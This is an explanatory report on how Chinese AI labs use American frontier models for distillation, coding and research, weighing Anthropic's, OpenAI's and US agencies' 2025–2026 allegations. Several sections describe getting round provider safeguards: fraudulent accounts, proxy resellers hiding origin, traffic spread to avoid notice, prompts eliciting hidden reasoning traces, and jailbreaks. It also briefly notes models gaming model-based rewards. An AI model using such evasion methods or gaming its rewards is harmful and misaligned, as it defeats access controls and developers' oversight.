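# Chinese AI labs' reliance on American frontier models for coding, research and distillation

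## How Chinese developers use American models, and what counts as reliance

Chinese AI companies make several of the world's strongest AI models, and they use American models while developing them. Some of this is ordinary tool use, in which engineers ask an American model to write software or help with research. The rest is distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from training competing models this way, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

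Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on these practices. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), based on a Reuters investigation, cites a US official who said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

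### The companies

A 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names six Chinese developers. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer in 2023, shook stock markets in early 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) makes GLM, and StepFun, in Shanghai, makes the Step models. The sixth, MiniMax, is also in Shanghai. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie, and that Z.ai earns a similar share by running models on its customers' own infrastructure.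 The six companies release many of their models as open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

The agencies list American models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). These companies make most frontier models, which are the most capable at a given time.

### Where another model's output can enter training

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of words of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but answers questions poorly. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model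 makes its own attempts at a task, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

Example answers are the easiest thing to take from a stronger model. A developer sends it questions through its API, the interface through which software queries a model on its owner's servers, then stores the replies and uses them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" today is better described as making synthetic training data. The original technique, published by Google researchers in 2015, trained one model to match the probabilities that another assigned to its possible outputs. Commercial APIs do not provide enough information to do this.

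Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are often more useful to a student model than the answer alone, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. American companies mostly hide them. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

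A stronger model can also help with RL without supplying any text for the student to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the scores could serve as the reward. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek ran live training this way, because it had spread its access so widely, and thinks the traffic was a small experiment. The stronger model can also write the tasks. RL needs many problems with reliable checks, and good ones are expensive. After visiting Chinese labs in spring 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he had heard American companies spend more than $10 million on a single training environment. Researchers at the Chinese labs spent much of their time building environments themselves and complained that domestic suppliers did poor work.

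The attempts themselves are much harder to borrow, because in RL the student has to learn from what it wrote. Lambert notes that generating those attempts uses most of the compute. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, uses this point to argue that reliance is not heavy. Beren holds that the large jumps in capability come from RL with checkable answers, and that distilled data mostly provides a "cold start", enough early skill for the student to succeed now and then so that there is something to reward. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a developer can skip even the cold start, by training one reasoning model from a pre-trained base with RL alone, though less efficiently and with odder results.

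### Distillation, coding agents and research assistance

Chinese labs use Claude and GPT for coding and research, which have little to do with training a student model on another model's outputs. Public debate tends to call all of these uses distillation.

A coding agent is a model that uses tools to write, run and correct code over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best known. Chinese labs use such agents to write their own software, including the software that trains their models. All the developers Lambert describes from the 2026 visits mentioned building with Claude, and some also used the command-line tools for Kimi or GLM. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, which covers a tour of many of the same companies, also describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their models, although the service is unavailable in China.

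Research assistance covers jobs such as cleaning data, sorting it and analysing experiments. It is hard to separate from distillation. Lambert thinks most of what is called distillation is fairly benign data processing, in which a lab uses many tokens of a model's output to refine existing material into a few good training tokens. A workable test is whether the student model learns to predict words that the American model wrote. By this test, using Claude only to pick out bad documents for deletion is research assistance, while training the student on documents that Claude has rewritten is distillation.

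The distinction matters because losing access would affect each use differently. If Anthropic closed every Chinese account tomorrow, a student model already trained on Claude's answers would keep what it had learned, and its maker would be affected only when it needed a better teacher for its next model. Engineers who write code with Claude would lose its help the same day, though the software they had already written would still run.

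Usage records do not always separate these cases. Lambert points out that Anthropic did not say whether the traffic it detected came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code. The three US agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code both for distillation, to improve its M2 model, and for internal software development. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a lab in Beijing that uses Claude only for debugging still breaks Anthropic's rules.

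### Reliance as a counterfactual

Reliance here means how much slower, more expensive or weaker Chinese models would be without American ones. Nobody can observe that directly. Use is far easier to observe, and much of the argument in Washington rests on inferring reliance from use. The agencies' advisory, for example, concludes from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, came to a different view from the public evidence available that spring. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor, and that a developer can use it only as one part of a larger training process.

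The number of exchanges a developer collects from a model is a poor guide to how much they help. Anthropic attributes about 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to Moonshot and MiniMax. Lambert estimates that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, against 20 billion in the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, and accepts that so much material could improve a model's post-training. But researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's outputs. Much smaller amounts of data can also be useful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model at around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic attributes only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which would come close to that amount at Lambert's upper figure of 25,000 tokens each. Lambert nonetheless expects them to have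 had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

The larger problem with counting exchanges is that a lab may use a product heavily because it is the cheapest good option, even when another is nearly as good. Beren, whose own company distils from models, says it does so because paying human experts to write out solutions is slow and expensive, and suspects that Chinese labs have the same reason. China has plenty of such experts. Kevin Xu, who also visited the labs, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that China lacks a proper training-data industry but could build one without much difficulty, and expects that losing American teacher models would be a "temporary setback". Amplifying (2026) notes that Moonshot and Z.ai both ship their own coding agents in the style of Claude Code. Strong open-weight models can also serve as teachers, which Lambert says in *How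 distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* removes the need for the Claude or GPT APIs.

However, a Chinese substitute may exist only because of earlier access to American models. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If that is right, an engineer who switches from Claude Code to Moonshot's agent is still drawing on Claude indirectly. Chinese labs also distil from each other, as Beren observes, so what one lab gains from an American model can reach several others. Estimates of reliance therefore depend on the comparison used. If Chinese labs had never had American models, they might be far behind where they are now. If they lost access from now on, they would keep their present models, their data and the skills of their staff, so the loss could be much smaller. Evidence about past distillation bears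 mainly on the first comparison, but a government deciding whether to tighten access needs the second.

Even then, the answer for China differs by lab and by skill. Xu expects a cut-off to hurt independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun more than Alibaba or ByteDance, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Lambert judged in February 2026 that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work, which made it an unusually valuable teacher model, but expected that advantage to fade within months as others caught up. For mathematics, labs already had many teacher models to choose from.

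Epoch AI has made one of the few attempts to estimate how much training on frontier models' outputs helps a lab that spends less on computing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch tentatively guesses that such training narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. The estimate rests on a handful of benchmark comparisons, and it describes what a lab could gain in principle, which may differ from what any Chinese lab has gained.

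### What the two sides do not dispute

No party to this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic and the US agencies call it widely used and legitimate. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate, and academics routinely distil from commercial models in their research. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) surveys models from NVIDIA and Google as well as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In the newest method, a lab trains several copies of its own model, each in one field such as mathematics or code, and has these specialists grade every token that a single student model generates. When a Chinese technical report mentions distillation, the term may well refer to this method, which involves no American model.

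The disagreement is about permission, concealment and scale. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher company's terms of use or access rules; US officials and companies prefer to call it "malicious" or "adversarial", or speak of "attacks". Toner describes this as a breach of contract, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. In July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Concealment is harder to defend as standard practice. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that pass Chinese customers' requests to American models and hide where the requests come from.

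Scale seems to have changed how the companies respond. Their terms have prohibited training competing models on their models' outputs for years, and Lambert recalls that American academics and small open-model builders worried about the restriction in 2022 and 2023. No company took action against the smaller builders, and the worry faded.

### Timeline

The main public events up to early December 2026 were these:

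- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, which many commentators call a Sputnik moment for American AI, according to Just Security.
- **12 February 2026:** OpenAI tells a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.
- **23 February 2026:** Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google also reports an attack on Gemini that month, of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.
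- **23 April 2026:** News breaks of a White House memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China, the subject of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).
- **22 July 2026:** Six days after Moonshot releases Kimi K3, a senior White House official accuses it of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026).
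- **8 September 2026:** The NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory on the six Chinese companies.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic adds technical safeguards against the extraction of reasoning traces, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
- **20 November 2026:** The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) publishes a joint report with the finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

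## What OpenAI and Anthropic say they detected

The companies that sell access to frontier models have the most direct evidence of unauthorised distillation, because every request passes through their systems. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this within days of R1's release in January 2025. Anthropic has since made more detailed accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and against Alibaba in June.

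### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

According to Fortune (2025), rumours that DeepSeek had distilled American models began in December 2024 with V3, the general-purpose model from which it built R1, and increased after R1 came out. Few models could then reason step by step, and the best known, OpenAI's o1, had been available in preview only since September 2024. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, but o1 also set out its visible answers in steps, and Fortune suggested that these could be enough to help train a rival.

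In autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). The Decoder reports that Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts because they suspected systematic distillation. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

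OpenAI did not release the evidence. It declined to give Fortune any details, and Data Center Dynamics noted that it had offered no proof. The press reports from that month give no figures for accounts, requests or tokens, and their only basis for connecting the traffic to DeepSeek is what Microsoft's researchers believed. DeepSeek also had an ordinary reason to query OpenAI's models, since its R1 paper reports results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. But benchmarking takes few requests and would hardly look like bulk extraction. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

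In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee also made findings about user data, censorship and restricted Nvidia chips. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI influenced the committee's work, so the distillation finding adds little independent support to OpenAI's existing allegation. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

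OpenAI sent the same committee another memo on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg saw it, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work while training R1's successor. OpenAI's internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached American models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that it had found networks of unauthorised resellers. It said most of the distillation it saw came from China and some occasionally came from Russia.

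This charge was more specific than the January 2025 one because OpenAI now described the methods and tied them to DeepSeek's staff. Bloomberg's account still contains no figures. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

Politicians and witnesses have grown more certain about R1 than the published evidence warrants. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded to the memo by saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In testimony to the committee that April, Mahmood, who has written on AI policy for the America First Policy Institute, stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. But the memo, as Bloomberg described it, mainly concerned how DeepSeek was gathering data for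 later models, and it does not establish how DeepSeek made R1.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to an article by Nature's news team that Scientific American republished as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

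According to GMT8 Press, DeepSeek wrote in the paper's supplementary information that it had pre-trained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training. But it acknowledged that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

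How much this concession matters depends on where R1's ability came from. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone and rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 also learned from example answers and reached 79.8%, so nearly all of its score on this test was achievable without examples to copy. The first round of examples lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the set. If that set included OpenAI's reasoning, it did not visibly improve R1's mathematics at that stage.

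However, RL still needs a base model that sometimes produces the right answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the correct answer is among the base model's 15 or so most likely answers, training can move it to the top. V3-Base was good at producing correct answers, and text from OpenAI's models on the web may be part of the reason. If so, R1 benefited from American models even if nobody at DeepSeek distilled anything. The same would be true of any developer that has trained on recent web pages.

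Outside experts mostly found the denial credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate it suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. DeepSeek could still have used such examples without needing them. It has not published its training data, so the public has to take its word, as it does with OpenAI's claims.

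The denial is also narrower than the accusation. DeepSeek's two statements cover reasoning examples and pre-training text. R1 also learned from answers to non-reasoning questions, such as writing tasks, and DeepSeek took some of these answers from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. Neither statement covers the source of those answers. The paper also dates from September 2025, before OpenAI's memo of February 2026.

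### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published a far more detailed post about the three campaigns it had found. It said it had attributed each campaign to a lab "with high confidence" by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. It added that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

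A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete, transparent reasoning, which any business customer might write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It probably had to look across accounts because the volume on each one could seem ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, and someone working with a coding agent can reach that number in normal use, since the agent sends a new request at almost every step.

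#### DeepSeek: over 150,000 exchanges

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest. Anthropic says it targeted Claude's reasoning across many kinds of task, used Claude to grade answers, and had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions and answers into versions that Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic thinks the rewrites were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, which has little to do with catching up in capability.

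The accounts sent synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and followed identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which an operator spreads requests over many accounts to get more through and avoid notice. It then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. If Anthropic read the metadata correctly, this is strong evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of the company's plans. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks that a small team very likely did the work and that much of DeepSeek's training organisation did not know about it.

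#### Moonshot AI: over 3.4 million exchanges

Moonshot's requests covered agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the development of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified the campaign by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Later, Moonshot became more selective and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

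The mention of senior staff makes it harder for Moonshot to dismiss the traffic as a few engineers breaking the rules on their own, which could explain the smaller DeepSeek campaign.

#### MiniMax: over 13 million exchanges

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the total, and its requests concentrated on agentic coding and on using and coordinating tools. Anthropic again relied on metadata and infrastructure, but it could also check the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product roadmap. It noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the traffic from data collection through to launch.

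While this was going on, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it. The switch fits distillation well, because a lab collecting examples wants them from the best available model. It would also fit engineers using Claude to write software, since heavy users of coding agents tend to move to a new model as soon as it comes out. The sudden shift of nearly half the traffic suggests central control, and together with the match to the roadmap it makes a product-development project the most likely explanation. But software work for a new model would also follow the roadmap, so the timing alone cannot establish how much of the traffic ended up as training data.

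### Claude as a grader

Anthropic counts DeepSeek's grading requests as distillation, although the student model is trained with Claude's scores rather than its text. Claude receives a list of criteria and an answer, and returns a score for the answer's quality.

This is most useful for questions that no program can check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run code against tests, but it cannot measure whether an explanation is clear. Guo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek used its own V3 as the judge for such questions when training R1. V3 compared two answers to the same question four times, in random order so that their position would not affect the result. DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. It trained a separate reward model on these pairs and used that model to score answers during RL.

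These figures support Lambert's doubt that Claude graded answers during a live training run. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, 512 at each of 10,400 steps, so 150,000 grades would cover less than 3% of them. But 150,000 exchanges could provide a useful part of the data for preparing a reward model beforehand. R1's 66,000 pairs required at least 264,000 judgements from V3. If DeepSeek had used all its exchanges with Claude for such comparisons, it could have judged 37,500 pairs in the same way, more than half of R1's set. The real number must be lower, because DeepSeek divided the exchanges among several purposes.

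DeepSeek avoided model-based rewards for reasoning tasks because, over a long training run, the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without getting better at the tasks. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference scores only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A stronger grader such as Claude ought to be harder to exploit, which would be a reason to want it, but Anthropic has not said whether using Claude this way improved DeepSeek's models.

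### The letter about Alibaba

Anthropic's next accusation involved more traffic than the first three combined. In a letter of 10 June 2026 to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which was about to hold a hearing on AI, and Warren is its senior Democrat.

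The press reported the letter two weeks later. Bloomberg saw a copy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, and Anthropic had made the same accusation to White House officials. The requests targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by an American think tank, also lists tasks with many steps as a target. These skills are similar to those Anthropic says MiniMax was after.

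Over those 45 days the accounts averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account, a level of use that would hardly stand out. In the passages that journalists quoted, Anthropic describes the people behind the accounts as "affiliated with" Alibaba, which is vaguer than the February terms "specific researchers" and "senior staff". The phrase could cover employees, contractors or a supplier.

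*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes more of the letter. Anthropic warned that distillation would turn American research spending into a "massive subsidy" for geopolitical competitors and help Chinese companies reach the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner. It called the campaign "brazen" and said it came just weeks after the White House had promised to act against such copying. By Anthropic's dates, though, the campaign began the day before news of the White House memorandum broke. If the account is right, the operators continued for six weeks after the new policy but did not start in defiance of it.

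Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter. SCSP records a denial from Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about the supply of computer chips. The public record on this campaign is therefore almost entirely Anthropic's account.

### How much text 16 million exchanges could contain

Companies count exchanges because their systems log them, but models learn from tokens. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 164 to 410 billion tokens, before rounding, for their 16.4 million exchanges. Olmo 3, which had 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, is a sensible comparison because the Allen Institute for AI also used distillation to develop it (CNAS, 2026).

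The table applies the same assumption to each lab, including Alibaba, which Lambert's estimate predates.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |
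| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion | 14 to 36 |

DeepSeek's share of the February total is under 1%. Lambert suspects that Anthropic nonetheless put DeepSeek first in its post because it is the Chinese lab Americans have heard of. The figure covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected. OpenAI had just accused DeepSeek of collecting outputs from its models too, and Lambert warns that nobody knows how much the labs used other American models.

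The amounts for MiniMax and Alibaba look large however the table is read. Lambert thinks a fine-tuning set of 200 billion tokens, ten times the size of Olmo 3's, would be very reasonable, and MiniMax's exchanges could have supplied most or all of a set that size.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. A coding agent normally sends the model the whole conversation so far with every new request, including files and earlier steps. Much of a 25,000-token exchange can therefore be text that the customer supplied or that Claude had already written. If Claude wrote only 1,000 new tokens each time, the 16.4 million exchanges would contain 16.4 billion tokens of its writing, slightly less than Olmo 3's set. Anthropic processed the traffic and could provide a measured figure, but its February post gives only the number of exchanges.

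A lab would also discard some of what it collected, such as answers with errors or repetition. The table is best read as the volume that passed through the accounts. The amount used in training is unknown and may be much smaller.

Lambert suggests that labs collect so much because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and producing synthetic data uses a lot of computing. Buying answers through an API shifts that work onto an American company's chips, and Lambert thinks getting round an access ban is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors into China. Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its post that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. Both can be true of different steps, since a lab can use another company's chips to generate the answers but needs its own to train on them.

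### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that Chinese labs collected American models' outputs is good. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, called it strong in her Senate testimony and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published findings about such activity. Anthropic's account of MiniMax is the most persuasive because it covers who collected the outputs, how many, on what subjects and when. Outsiders cannot observe any of this from the finished model alone.

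The number of exchanges is less certain than the fact that labs collected them. In one case, according to Anthropic, a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To count one lab's exchanges, Anthropic had to separate them from the rest, and it does not explain in its post how it did so. Some of the traffic it assigned to a lab may have come from engineers writing ordinary software. The counts could just as easily be too low. Anthropic can miss accounts, and Uren notes that transfer stations sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a lab could train on Claude's answers without sending a request itself.

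Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's findings because the logs remain private, although the company shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains totals, descriptions and one approximated prompt. SCSP cautions that the figures are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified, and that they are minimums covering different periods. The total also depends on rounding. SCSP's headline figure for the four labs is 44.8 million exchanges, while their individual minimums add up to 45.35 million.

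Logs also record nothing after an answer leaves the company's servers. Anthropic cannot see whether a lab trained on an answer, threw it away or used it to fix a bug, or how the lab's model would have turned out without it. Yet it wrote in February that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its description of the traffic cannot establish that claim, which would need evidence about training, such as a comparison of the same model with and without the collected data.

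Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse. In its memo, OpenAI warned of risks to national security, but it also has a business interest, since DeepSeek gives away a product that OpenAI sells. Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. In the June letter, it asked Congress to limit China's access to computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that American labs can share information about distillation, according to RANE (2026). It also wanted Washington to penalise Chinese labs that break the rules, and pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York.

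These interests are a reason to discount the companies' claims about consequences more than their claims about traffic. Anthropic admitted that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its defences, and then, four months after announcing better detection, that nearly 25,000 more had done so on a larger scale. These admissions are awkward for a company preparing to sell shares, and one that wanted only to impress investors might not have published them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how defensible Anthropic's lead over Chinese rivals is.

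The growth from February to June is also hard to interpret because the two disclosures cover different companies and periods. It could mean that Chinese labs were distilling more or that Anthropic had become better at detecting it.

Some critics have called Anthropic's complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its counts are right. A lawsuit against the Chinese labs might have tested the counts by putting the logs before a court, but Anthropic had announced none when Lichtenberg wrote, the day after its February post. The three US agencies' September advisory names all four of the labs that Anthropic accused.

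## What the US government alleges, and how China answers

Intelligence agencies can learn things that an AI company's logs do not record. For example, they could find out whether a Chinese lab trained a model on Claude's answers by intercepting the lab's internal messages or recruiting one of its engineers. American officials made three main public accusations in 2026, in April, July and September, each more specific than the last. They have published their conclusions but very little of the evidence, though outsiders can check some details against the models' release dates.

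### The White House memorandum of 23 April

In a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. In the passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

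The State Department soon followed with a cable that named companies. According to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, they included DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three that Anthropic had accused in February. The figure of tens of thousands of accounts is also close to Anthropic's count. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about the campaigns, but in April that information could have come largely from the AI companies.

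According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said foreign developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models through these campaigns. Five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of how Chinese companies develop AI.

The promised response was modest too. The administration would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them to develop good defensive practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare said it was "underwhelmed". Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to publicly list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

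Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see this timing as political. They argue that Washington used the issue of distillation to unite Congress and the executive behind one agenda. The two steps came on consecutive days, which fits that reading, but Axios pointed out that the accusation could also complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. An analyst quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

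### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The White House made its most specific accusation after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models. In a blind test of front-end coding (the part of a website or app that users see), developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

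Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also said that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation, according to Quartz (2026), and had acquired restricted Nvidia chips. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The administration defended open-weight models the same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). It objected to how Moonshot had made K3, but not in principle to companies giving their models away.

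#### Eighteen days of access

Fable 5 was very new when Moonshot announced K3. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended it for everyone on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Access returned on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable through ordinary channels for about 18 days before it announced K3, with only three of those days in June.

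Lambert concludes that Fable's answers probably had no impact on K3's training. Labs mainly use a stronger model's answers early in post-training, for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then generate and filter more examples, often train again, and improve the model with extensive RL. Lambert describes this process as long and strenuous for a model as good as K3. Moonshot would have had to use Fable's answers near the beginning, but by July it must have been near the end.

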